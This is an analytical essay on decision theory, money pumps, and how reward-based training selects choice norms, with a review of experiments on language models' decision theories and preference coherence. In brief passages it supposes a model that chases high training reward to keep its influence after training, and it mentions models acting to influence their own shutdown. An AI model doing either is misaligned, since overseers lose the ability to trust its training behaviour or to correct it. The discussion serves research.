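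With circular preferences, the stronger rule can also leave an agent with no permitted choice. Suppose the academic pays $20 to swap job 1 for job 2, then refuses to pay another $20 for job 3 because they like it less than job 1, which they gave up. If the dean now offers job 1 back for $20, they can't keep job 2, because they like it less than job 3, which they refused. They can't take job 1 either, because they would be back in the same job with $40 less.

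The simple rule doesn't make an agent resolute, since it involves no plan and doesn't lead to the best one. The stronger rule comes closer, because it gives up separability and can override a preference. But in the lock-in tree it works only if the agent compares whole prospects. Then the rule forbids taking A, because that would make the agent's whole prospect worth 0.400, and it has already turned down B with the fee, worth 0.419 from the start. If the agent considers only what it can still get, A looks better than the B it turned down, and the rule allows the swap. A memory rule that works in this tree therefore amounts to resolute or history-dependent choice.

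Both rules also require the agent to recognize which trades belong together. Someone who sells an umbrella on a dry morning may sensibly buy it back for more when the forecast changes, but the simple rule would forbid this. And an agent whose trades take place in separate sessions may not notice that they add up to a loss. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, the models answered each question without seeing the others. When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, so a trader who wanted to exploit the model would ask the questions separately.

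### What real agents have that the theorems leave out

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposes studying selection directly. He defines a selection theorem as a result about what kind of agent natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favor across a broad class of environments. He counts the coherence theorems as examples. He thinks they show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, though Thornley denies that any theorem shows this. Wentworth also expects selection to favor undominated strategies, all else equal. But consistency has drawbacks, so all else often won't be equal.

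Wentworth himself thinks the current theorems rest on the wrong assumptions for real agents. They assume that the agent and its environment interact only through ready-made bets that the environment offers. They also leave out internal states that change as the agent acts. His example in *Why Subagents?* (2019) is a financial market. Past trades determine how much wealth each investor has, so a market can hold different portfolios at the same prices. Idealized markets waste nothing and nobody can exploit them, yet in general no single utility function represents their behavior.

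Wentworth adds that path dependence in an agent's choices usually doesn't affect whether the agent is selected, as long as it doesn't waste resources. This helps explain how resolute and history-dependent choosers could survive selection, since their choices depend on more than the options still available to them. But his argument doesn't yet cover uncertainty, where Independence applies. He conjectures that a similar result holds there, but calls the problem wide open.

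### The norms that exploitation can and can't separate

In place of Avoidance, Bales suggests the weaker claim that exploitation pushes AGI to resemble an unexploitable agent, especially in situations that are likely to arise and carry a serious risk of exploitation. This seems right. It counts against naive choosers that violate Independence wherever they would pay to switch and then pay to switch back, and against sophisticated choosers with the same preferences wherever someone sells them locks. Circular preferences are a liability under either norm. But unless traders seek these agents out, such offers are probably rare, so the pressure is weak.

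Expected utility maximizers lose nothing in these trees. The same is true of resolute and history-dependent choosers with the lock-in valuation, and of agents with preferential gaps that follow the Caprice Rule. Exploitation therefore can't favor one of these over another. If training favors one, it must be for some other reason, such as how much memory each needs or how much reward it earns.

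## What training by reward selects for

Reward-based training compares agents by how much reward they collect, so it can distinguish between agents even when no trader could exploit any of them. Suppose developers put an agent through the lock-in tree many times, and its reward each time is the money it ends up with. A naive chooser with the lock-in valuation takes the sure million whenever it reaches the choice, so it averages $667,000. A sophisticated chooser pays for the lock and averages $990,000. A resolute chooser and an agent that maximizes expected money both average $1 million.

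The resolute chooser loses its place when the developers offer A and B on their own. It takes the sure million, while the maximizer takes the half chance of $3 million and averages $1.5 million. In millions of dollars, the average rewards are:

| Agent | Lock-in tree | A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| Sophisticated | 0.990 | 1.0 |
| Resolute or history-dependent | 1.000 | 1.0 |
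| Maximizes expected money | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| Maximizes expected square root of money | 0.667 | 1.0 |

The sophisticated chooser loses $10,000 in the lock-in tree because of its norm and $500,000 in the simple choice because of its valuation. Training therefore penalizes how this agent values gambles more than how it plans, unless lock-in trees are more than fifty times as common as simple choices.

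The larger loss is also easier to detect in training. B's payouts vary so much that a learner using only total payouts needs about 20,000 episodes of the lock-in tree to reduce the standard error of its average to $10,000. In the simple choice, nine episodes are enough to reduce it to $500,000.

So average reward selects against the lock-in valuation whichever norm the agent follows. It favors expected utility maximizers whose utility is the reward itself, not all agents that satisfy Independence. The agent that maximizes the expected square root of money satisfies every axiom, yet it ties with the naive chooser for last place. It would come first if the developers made the reward equal to the square root of the money.

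### Why the three procedures agree

Most reinforcement learning aims to maximize expected return, so it favors an agent that maximizes expected utility, where utility is the agent's total reward. The reward the agent has already collected adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best. The probability of having reached the current node can't change that either.

The best policy for the whole episode therefore contains the best continuation at every node the agent might reach. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the principle of optimality in the 1950s. It lets an algorithm find the best policy by working back from the end, one step at a time.

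Reward doesn't distinguish between naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers if they all maximize expected return. Except in ties, they take the same actions and earn the same reward.

This depends on three conditions. The developers have to score the policy by an average. The agent has to remember whatever affects what comes next. And the environment has to react to what the agent does, not to the policy that produced it.

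Thornley and colleagues' maze agents failed the second condition. They couldn't remember their earlier runs, so randomizing earned them the most reward.

### Many gambles in one episode

The lock-in valuation can do much better when an episode contains several gambles. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B three times in a row, with separate coin tosses, and cares about its total. Under the extended version of its valuation, which gives shortfalls three times the weight of excesses, taking A every time is worth $3 million and taking B every time is worth $3.375 million. A resolute chooser therefore takes B each time and averages $4.5 million, as much as the agent that maximizes expected money.

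A sophisticated chooser with the same valuation takes A each time. At the last choice, whatever it has won so far adds the same amount to both options, so it prefers the sure million. Since it expects to take A then, the same reasoning leads it to take A at the second choice and at the first. It ends up with $3 million, $1.5 million less than the resolute chooser's average. The norm makes this large difference even though nobody has sold the agent a lock.

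*On The Independence Axiom* recounts a general argument of this kind that Stuart Armstrong made in 2009. If an agent faces many independent lotteries whose outcomes don't vary too widely, the total becomes more predictable relative to its size, so the agent should treat the lotteries almost as if only their averages mattered. An agent that violates Independence could therefore survive training on average reward by treating a long series of gambles as a single decision. It has to be resolute or history-dependent to do this, because a separable agent considers only the gambles that remain.

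### Scores that are not averages

Developers who worry about rare disasters may prefer a score that gives more weight to bad episodes. One such score is *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst *x*% of episodes. Usually *x* is small, but we use 80% here so that we can reuse the lock-in tree.

If the agent plans to take A, the worst 80% of episodes are the 33.3% that end with nothing and another 46.7% that end with $1 million, so the score is $583,000. If it plans to take B, the worst 80% are the 66.7% that end with nothing and another 13.3% that end with $3 million, so the score is $500,000. The best plan is therefore to take A.

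But if the agent applies the same score to the options it can still reach at the choice node, it prefers B, because A gives it $1 million and the worst 80% of B's outcomes average $1.125 million. That 80% includes all of the losing half and part of the winning half. This agent also reverses its preference, but in the opposite direction from the lock-in agent.

The reversal happens because episodes that miss the choice node already make up part of the worst 80%, so only the worst 70% of outcomes after the node count toward the score. On that measure, B is worth just $857,000. If the missed branch had paid $5 million instead, every outcome after the node would have been in the worst 80%, and the agent should have taken B. The best-scoring policy therefore has to depend on how likely the agent was to miss the node and what it would have received if it had, as under Machina's rule.

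The agent also has to keep track of past reward. Suppose that before the agent chooses between A and B, a coin toss gives it either nothing or $3 million. The best policy is to take B after winning nothing and A after winning $3 million. This scores $2.44 million, compared with $2.25 million for always taking B and $2.125 million for always taking A.

Conditional value at risk has a formula that explains this result. If *X* is the total reward and α the share of episodes that count, the score is the largest value, over all targets *b*, of

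*b* − (average shortfall of *X* below *b*) / α

In the coin-toss example, the best target is $4 million. An agent that has already won $3 million can reach it for certain by taking A. An agent that has won nothing can't reach it, but B leaves a smaller average shortfall than A.

Once the agent knows the target and how much reward it still needs, Bellman's principle applies again, and the agent maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function that penalizes shortfalls below the target. But the right target depends on the whole decision tree, so the same agent can act like a different expected utility maximizer in another tree. Gul and Lantto found the same pattern in agents that satisfy betweenness.

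Algorithms that apply the score step by step don't find this policy in general. Suppose that in the lock-in tree the agent can pay $10,000 at the start to lock in A. Three methods give different results:

| Method | Pays for the lock? | Takes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize the whole policy, with history in the state | No | A | $583,000 |
| Predict later choices and score the whole outcome | Yes | A | $573,000 |
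| Replace each later gamble with its own score | No | B | $500,000 |

The second method makes the agent a sophisticated chooser. The agent predicts that it would take B, which it doesn't want beforehand, so it gives something up to prevent that. The third method works backward through the decision tree, which gives a consistent plan but effectively optimizes a different score.

A score that isn't an average can select for a choice norm, and which norm it favors depends partly on the algorithm. If developers compare whole episodes and let the policy see its past rewards, training favors something like Machina's chooser. If they build a risk measure into each step, they may get a sophisticated chooser or an agent that folds back.

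### An environment that knows the policy

Agents that follow different norms can also earn different rewards if the environment reacts to the agent's policy. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

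Suppose the agent would pay with probability *p*, and the predictor pays out on tails with the same probability. The agent's expected return is

½ × (−100*p*) + ½ × (10,000*p*) = 4,950*p*

An agent that always pays averages $4,950, and one that always refuses gets nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so an updating expected utility maximizer refuses. An updateless agent pays, and so does a resolute one that adopted its plan before the toss.

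Selection between whole policies favors paying, because a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing earns nothing. The usual *policy gradient* methods instead make an action more likely when the reward that follows it in the same episode is higher than expected, and less likely when it is lower. On heads, the agent learns that paying costs $100. On tails, it makes no choice, so the $10,000 doesn't count in favor of any action. As *p*, the probability of paying, rises, the true average reward rises at a rate of $4,950, which is a $5,000 gain on tails minus a $50 loss on heads. The standard method includes only the loss, so it trains the agent to refuse.

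*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the correct gradient for environments that change with the policy. It includes two terms that the standard gradient leaves out, one for how the policy changes the rewards and one for how it changes what happens next. In the coin-toss case, the first term accounts for the $5,000. An algorithm can include that term only if it can estimate how the predictor responds to a change of policy.

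The standard method does worse in a symmetric version of the case. The predictor now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Refusing does worse in both outcomes, but the standard gradient still favors it, because after either result the agent sees only that paying costs $100. Training can therefore lead an agent to a dominated strategy, which is a problem for the argument that training removes such strategies.

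### What learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for *value-based* learners. These learners estimate the average future reward of each action in each situation, and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. The environments in the paper respond to the learner's actions and also to the probabilities with which the learner chooses them.

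They proved that if the learner's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available, given that the learner has that policy. If some other action were better, the learner would eventually discover this and change its policy.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, which uses smaller numbers, an agent that always takes one box gets 10 and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the predictor expects, taking both boxes adds 5. Taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, though it earns half as much. Bellman's equation fails here too, because it holds the contents of the opaque box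 fixed when comparing the two actions.

Refusing is also the only ratifiable policy in the coin-toss case, because paying always costs $100 once the coin has landed heads. Value-based learners and standard policy gradients therefore both favor what an updating expected utility maximizer would do.

However, a learner that stops exploring can stay with a policy that isn't ratifiable. If it starts out taking one box and never tries both, it never finds out that both would pay more. Much also depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts the agent's actual action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, Bell and colleagues point out that the problem becomes an ordinary one. The learner then finds money in the opaque box more often when it takes one box, so it learns to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*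 (2016) reports an earlier experiment in which unmodified learners facing Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma settled on the actions with the highest expected utility.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be, so the agent does best by randomizing evenly between two cities. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently thinks best can't do that, and instead keeps switching between cities as Death's predictions adjust. No choice norm describes its behavior well, because it has no stable policy.

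Bell and colleagues left policy gradients as an open question. Researchers have since worked on it under the name of *performative* reinforcement learning, in which a deployed policy changes its own environment. Basu and colleagues' example is a bank whose loan decisions affect the credit scores of later applicants. The literature distinguishes two goals:

- A policy is *performatively stable* if no other policy would do better in the environment that this policy has produced.
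- A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns more in the environment it produces than any other policy earns in its own.

Refusing to pay is stable in the coin-toss case, because when the predictor expects a refusal, refusing earns nothing and paying loses $50 on average. Paying is optimal but unstable. When the predictor expects payment, refusing earns $5,000 on average and paying earns only $4,950.

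The usual method in this literature is to train a policy, deploy it, observe how the environment changes, and train again. Chen and Huang (2025) explain in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this retraining aims at a stable policy, which can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount no matter how long the retraining continues. Their algorithm instead changes the policy slightly, measures the actual return in the resulting environment, and moves the policy in whichever direction raises that return. In the coin-toss case, raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.51 would raise the average by $49.50, so the algorithm would learn to pay. Their proof that the algorithm reaches the optimal policy requires that the environment respond smoothly to changes in the policy and that the objective include a sufficiently strong term rewarding randomness.

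Ordinary learning tends toward stability even in environments that respond abruptly. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes an algorithm that keeps separate weights for the actions in each state and shifts them toward the actions that have earned more. However the environment responds, the resulting mixture of policies approaches a weak form of stability, in which small changes to the policy no longer seem to help. A stronger form, stability against every rival policy, isn't always achievable. Both definitions evaluate a rival policy in the environment that the current policy has created, so they exclude any benefit from how the environment would respond to the rival, and that benefit is the reason to pay in the coin-toss case.

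### Selection between whole policies

An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how much the algorithm can matter when the reward stays the same. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. The agent averages 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so they expected the agent to defect.

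Agents trained with a standard policy gradient almost always defected. Adding *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often led agents in large populations to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but agents that had been cooperating had more points when the algorithm chose which ones to copy. More frequent copying strengthened the effect.

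The previous move in this game serves as a prediction, because the agent can no longer change it and it is evidence of the agent's policy. The comparison is imperfect, since an ordinary learner that cared about later rounds would also cooperate, whereas caring about the future doesn't help in the coin-toss case.

This effect can also arise without selection. Krueger and colleagues tested a value-based learner with no population, and in three of five runs it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Because it rarely changed its move, most of its data on cooperating came from times when it had also cooperated on the previous move, so it overestimated the value of cooperating. The researchers largely removed the effect in these small tests by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive.

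The development of an AI system combines both kinds of pressure. Policy gradients adjust the model within a training run, and developers then compare finished models and choose which to deploy or build on. If people respond to a model's known policy after deployment, the developers' comparison can favor a model because of those responses. Bell and colleagues give the example of human drivers who cut in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars drive cautiously. But developers choose between only a few models, while gradients adjust a model over many steps, so gradients probably have much more influence on details like a choice norm.

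Developers also often have an overseer, either a person or another model, score the agent's actions. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximize such a score. When the overseer scores actions by expected utility, the agent's behavior depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. In the coin-toss case, an overseer that evaluates the payment after seeing heads would score it as a loss of $100, while one that evaluates the agent's policy from before the toss would approve of paying. An agent could therefore learn to pay from an overseer that already approves of paying, even if no predictor appears in its training.

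### Growth and shared risk

Evolution and markets select by growth, which can favor different preferences than selection by average reward. In 1996, the economist Arthur Robson analyzed how selection by growth affects attitudes toward risk, distinguishing risks that individuals face separately from risks that they share.

Suppose copies of an agent can take a safe option that multiplies their descendants by 1.2 each generation, or gamble on a fair coin toss that doubles or halves them. If each copy tosses its own coin, the gamblers multiply by about 1.25 per generation and overtake the copies that play safe. If one toss decides the result for all of them, a good generation followed by a bad one leaves the gamblers where they started, and the safe copies overtake them. Each copy faces the same odds in both cases, so no utility function over its own descendants would lead it to gamble in the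 first case and play safe in the second.

When copies of an agent share a risk, selection can favor a preference for randomizing. Suppose option X triples a copy's descendants if a shared coin lands heads and leaves it with none if the coin lands tails, while option Y does the reverse. Copies that always choose the same option die out the first time the coin lands against them. But if each copy privately flips its own coin to choose between X and Y, their numbers grow by half in every generation, however the shared coin lands. Growth therefore selects for agents that would rather flip a coin than take either option, just as the mother in Machina's example would rather flip a coin than choose which child gets her one treat. This preference violates Independence if the outcomes include only what happens to the individual copy.

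Whether shared risk selects against Independence depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the size of the whole population, it doesn't, because the type that wins in the long run maximizes the expected logarithm of its population's growth, which is an ordinary expected utility.

Training usually resembles the case of separate risks, because developers run many episodes, each with its own random events, and average the results. Deployed copies of the same model may share risks, for example if they all trade in the same market. Growth would then matter if earning more money led to more copies of a model.

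### The dispute about growth rates

*On The Independence Axiom* defends violations of Independence using a growth-rate agent from ergodicity economics, a research program associated with Ole Peters. The program starts from the difference between the average outcome across many parallel runs and what happens to a single agent over time.

A bet discussed below the post shows this difference. Each flip of a fair coin either increases the agent's stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. An agent that stakes all its money in each of 100 rounds ends with about 130 times its starting money on average, but the median result is a loss of more than 99%. If it stakes a quarter of its money each round, it ends with only about 3.5 times its starting money on average, but the median result is nearly double what it started with.

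Training on average final wealth favors staking everything. Yet more than half of the average comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 60,000 runs. A developer who trains on a few thousand episodes will probably not see one. The agent could then learn to bet cautiously even though the official objective favors staking everything.

According to the post, an agent should evaluate gambles in whatever way maximizes growth over time, which depends on how its wealth changes. It should use the logarithm of wealth if gains and losses multiply its wealth, as in this bet, and wealth itself if they add fixed amounts. When two gambles are mixed with a third component, the agent's preference between them may change if that component switches from multiplying its wealth to adding to it. The post describes this as a violation of Independence.

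One commenter replied that the agent's preferences don't change, because it always wants the highest expected logarithm of final wealth and only its actions vary with the bets. When an agent with logarithmic utility faces many small bets with fixed payoffs, it treats each one almost as if only the average payoff mattered. The author answered that the growth-rate agent ignores risk completely when it faces many bets with fixed payoffs, even large ones, and so accepts bets that the logarithmic agent refuses. The commenter objected that an agent that ignores the risk of large losses can ruin itself, which is at odds with maximizing growth.

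The commenter seems right about growth. An agent that keeps reinvesting its wealth and is selected for the long-run growth of that wealth will act as if it had logarithmic utility, so it satisfies Independence. The author's agent differs from this one when it faces large fixed bets, but growth doesn't explain the difference.

The author's rule is harder to apply when an agent faces both multiplying and additive gambles. Another commenter noted that no single transformation of wealth suits both, and concluded that the rule can't compare them, which would violate Completeness. The author replied that the agent can use a different transformation for each gamble. A third commenter asked what the agent should do if it doesn't yet know which kind it will face later, as would often be the case for a trained agent.

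### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent can also appear to value gambles in an unusual way because it has to stay in operation. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose run ends when they exhaust their resources. It shows that this threat can make a rational agent avoid risk or seek it, and can bring the agent into conflict with the person it works for.

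Suppose an agent has $1 left and, after this round, ten more rounds that will each earn it 90 cents if it is still running. It can take a sure 90 cents now, or a bet with even odds of winning $3 or losing its last dollar. The bet gains $1 on average, but if losing ends the run, the agent's average gain over all the rounds is $5.50 if it bets and $9.90 if it plays safe. An agent that maximizes expected money would therefore take the 90 cents, and an observer who saw only that choice might think it disliked risk.

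If the agent instead needs $3 by the next round to continue, it may take even a bad bet, since it will have to stop unless it wins. Its employer may lose money on that bet. An employer who runs a thousand such agents may want the first agent to take the good bet if replacing an agent costs little.

Developers would have to rule out explanations like these before concluding that a cautious or reckless agent violates Independence. They could check whether the agent still avoids the bet when losing doesn't end the run.

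### From rewarded behavior to motives

Training rewards behavior, and different motives can produce the same behavior. The behavioral selection model describes training as a competition between patterns inside an AI that influence its behavior. A pattern gains influence when the actions it makes more likely earn reward, whatever its aim.

Suppose that training includes many simple choices between A and B and no predictors, and the agent learns to take B every time. The model allows for at least three kinds of agent that do equally well:

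- The agent wants reward, or something closely tied to it, and takes B because B earns more.
- The agent has some long-term goal of its own and takes B because it expects that a high score will let it keep its influence after training.
- The agent has a collection of habits that fit the training tasks, such as "take the option with the higher average" and "don't pay for locks".

All three earn the maximum reward, so reward alone doesn't favor any of them. Training may still favor one because the network learns it more easily, or because it also works in new tasks. An agent that relies on narrow habits will do badly when a new task calls for a habit it hasn't learned, and further training then strengthens broader patterns. If the range of tasks is limited, though, narrow habits may be enough.

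The three agents can follow different norms outside training. The agent that wants reward would probably keep maximizing expected reward. The agent with habits might take B in every tree that resembles those it was trained on and behave like a naive chooser in other trees.

The agent with a long-term goal is the hardest to predict. It takes B because a high average score is useful to it, so we can learn from training how it treats gambles over reward, but not over what it wants. It could be as cautious about its own goal as the lock-in agent is about money, and it could be either sophisticated or resolute in planning for that goal. Training on average reward would select against those preferences only where they led the agent to score worse.

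## What experiments on language models show

Bell and colleagues proved that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, and standard policy gradients push in the same direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an August 2026 test for this effect in a large language model. Training moved the model toward the predicted choices and also changed which decision theory it called correct.

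*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it had taken that action. It recommends taking only the opaque box, since agents who do that usually find the million dollars. *Functional decision theory*, a relative of updateless decision theory, evaluates an action by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure selected it wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. It also recommends taking one box.

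### Training a model against copies of itself

The researchers wrote 32 short prompts for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In each prompt, the model and a copy of it see the same text and each make one choice at the same time. In one, they are market vendors who can each hold their price or cut it. In another, each writes a haiku, and a checker looks only at whether the haiku mentions a river.

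Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gets 2 points in half of the prompts and 10 in the rest. The prompts avoid words like "prisoner" and "cooperate", but the model reliably recognized the game.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15. Training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 90% of the answers to a 2-point prompt cooperate. A cooperator scores about 0.8 and a defector about 1.8, so training makes defection more likely. The same is true whatever share of the group cooperates. Training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers.

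In the sample answers to the market prompt, the model holds its price at steps 1 and 35, reasoning that the other vendor, its copy, will reach the same conclusion. At step 70, it still notes that the copy reasons identically and that both would gain by holding, but it slashes the price because slashing earns more whatever the copy does.

In the 2-point prompts, two copies that always cooperate earn 1 point each, and two that always defect earn nothing. Some commenters thought a training algorithm that lowers reward must be broken. The researchers replied that standard algorithms improve a policy against fixed opponents, and that the trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent. Rewarding the copies for their combined score would favor cooperation in these prompts, and the researchers think AI companies probably do something like this when they train teams of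 agents.

The 10-point prompts are harder to interpret because the best shared policy can include some defection. If both copies cooperate with probability *p*, each averages 9*p* − 8*p*² points, which is highest when *p* is about 56%. An updateless agent that could randomize would therefore defect about 44% of the time, so defecting every time is still not the best shared policy.

### The change in stated views

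The researchers asked the model 1,000 times for its favorite decision theory. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

The researchers also used DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. One part tests whether a model can work out what different decision theories recommend. The other part has 130 questions about the model's own attitudes, and scores each answer as agreeing with evidential decision theory only, causal decision theory only, both or neither. Some of these questions don't mention a theory and just ask what to do, such as whether to vote in an election.

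Training moved 24 answers from "evidential only" to "causal only" and 2 the other way. Of those 24 answers, 8 were about situations with several parties, 7 about problems with a predictor, 3 about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and 3 about stag hunts, in which two hunters each do best by cooperating if the other does. Only 3 were about abstract questions, as were both answers that moved the other way. So the benchmark shows that the training carried over to other concrete problems, but the evidence that it changed the model's general philosophical views comes mostly from the open question.

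The researchers also checked other explanations. The trained model still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it still understood the theories. It also hadn't become more critical of LessWrong, a forum where rivals to causal decision theory are popular. It called the forum's users systematically overconfident 58 times out of 100, down from 80 before training.

But the study compares the trained model only with the original. It reports no comparison with copies trained to cooperate on the same prompts or trained on unrelated tasks, which would show how much of the shift came from rewarding defection. The researchers designed the environment to produce the effect with few resources, and they present the result as evidence that the effect is possible. They expect more varied training with several agents to push models toward causal reasoning more weakly, though companies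 may do far more of that training.

The experiment doesn't test a choice norm directly, because the model makes a single choice with no earlier plan or chance event. Similarly, DTBench doesn't measure updatelessness. A commenter suggested adding Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveler only if the driver predicts that the traveler will pay after reaching town. As in counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays, while an agent that updates refuses whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. One of the benchmark's developers said they would like to add a measure of updatelessness but it wasn't a priority.

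### Whether stated theory predicts behavior

In this study, training moved the model's choices and its stated views in the same direction, but it moved the choices more. In one benchmark question, the model reads that LessWrong users strongly favor taking one box, then chooses between the two main theories. The original model chose causal decision theory 11.8% of the time, and the trained model chose it 25.4% of the time. Even after training had converged on defection, the model usually endorsed the theory that recommends cooperating with a copy.

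The trained model's answers also depended on the wording. It answered yes 18 times out of 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, but never when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma.

The unanimous answers from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how those models would act. One commenter suspected that models give the answer they expect the user to want, since someone who asks about a niche theory probably likes it. A DTBench developer suggested another reason why stronger models endorse causal decision theory less, which is that AI companies may not yet train much on multi-agent problems that reward it. Both explanations could be true, and only a test of behavior would distinguish them.

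Other experiments have found gaps between models' hypothetical choices and their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which, according to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won.

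Blind judges preferred the text written for the model's higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve. Promising harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models were responding to the promised outcomes.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round, where there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its answers predicted. A model's description of what it would do in a decision tree is therefore weak evidence about its choice norm, and testing the norm requires having the model go through the tree.

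### Whether models' preferences satisfy the axioms

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that language models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had fewer preference cycles, with a rate below 1% in the largest, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged this in *Incoherent Values?* by varying outcomes by degree. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. The models failed to do so often enough that the researchers judged them less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Letting a model reason before answering affected coherence more than the model's size did.

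Some of these failures may reflect preferential gaps rather than incoherence. If Kay had to choose despite her preferential gap, she might pick six days at the beach over painting one time, and painting over seven days at the beach another time. Her answers would look just like the failures the critics count. A forced choice can't distinguish a preferential gap from an inconsistency, so neither study measures Completeness in the sense that matters here.

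Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by average return and risk, answering immediately with a single letter. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% of preferences over sets of three investments were transitive. All the models were risk averse, but their degree of risk aversion differed almost fourfold. The paper also reports a completeness score, but it measures how often a model answers with one of the options on the menu.

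Most of the models strongly favored one position on the menu when both options were identical. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly they preferred one of the first two. Buchanan and Foster call this a violation of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is different from the Independence axiom. They can't test Independence with their estimates of risk aversion either, because those estimates assume an expected utility formula.

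*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that models comply more when they reason before answering. But its test of Independence is too easy, because the lock-in agent would pass despite violating the axiom. In the sample question, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, and is told to maximize its monetary gain. The lock-in agent would choose the first option, since it prefers $30 to $20 both alone and in the mixture. To detect its violation, a question has to offer a choice between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one, and let the model decide how much it values each.

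Other results in the same paper suggest what asking such a question might show. With no goal specified, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger. An agent that maximizes average payout satisfies Independence. Buchanan and Foster found universal risk aversion, but their models had no chance to reason, which may explain the difference.

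Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested also strongly preferred a bet on red from an urn with known odds to the same bet from an urn with unknown odds. This looks like the ambiguity aversion that Elga and Gustafsson's money pumps exploit, but establishing it would also require offering bets on the other color.

Andrews reviewed this literature in *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026) and found no test of whether a model's choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. He proposes one in which the model divides a budget between assets that each pay off in a different state of the world. After several rounds at different prices, a computer can check whether any risk-averse or risk-neutral expected utility maximizer could have made all the choices. Andrews also suggests penalizing inconsistencies during training, which would push models toward expected utility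 directly, whether or not anyone exploited the models.

### Keeping to a plan

There don't seem to be any published experiments in which a language model gives something up to bind its later choice, or plans a gamble and can then back out. Cullen and colleagues' models sometimes gave something up to influence when they shut down, but this didn't restrict what they could choose later. A few other experiments come close to testing parts of the problem.

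*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for more. At each of 20 steps, an agent either takes a reward and ends the episode or keeps waiting for a larger one. An agent that waits ten steps and then gives in, without learning anything new, appears to have reversed its preference. But a 3% chance of carelessly taking the reward at each step would also make 46% of agents give in before the end. The researchers therefore track how the risk of giving in changes over time, since careless errors alone would keep it roughly constant. The agent can't bind itself to wait, so the task can't identify a sophisticated chooser.

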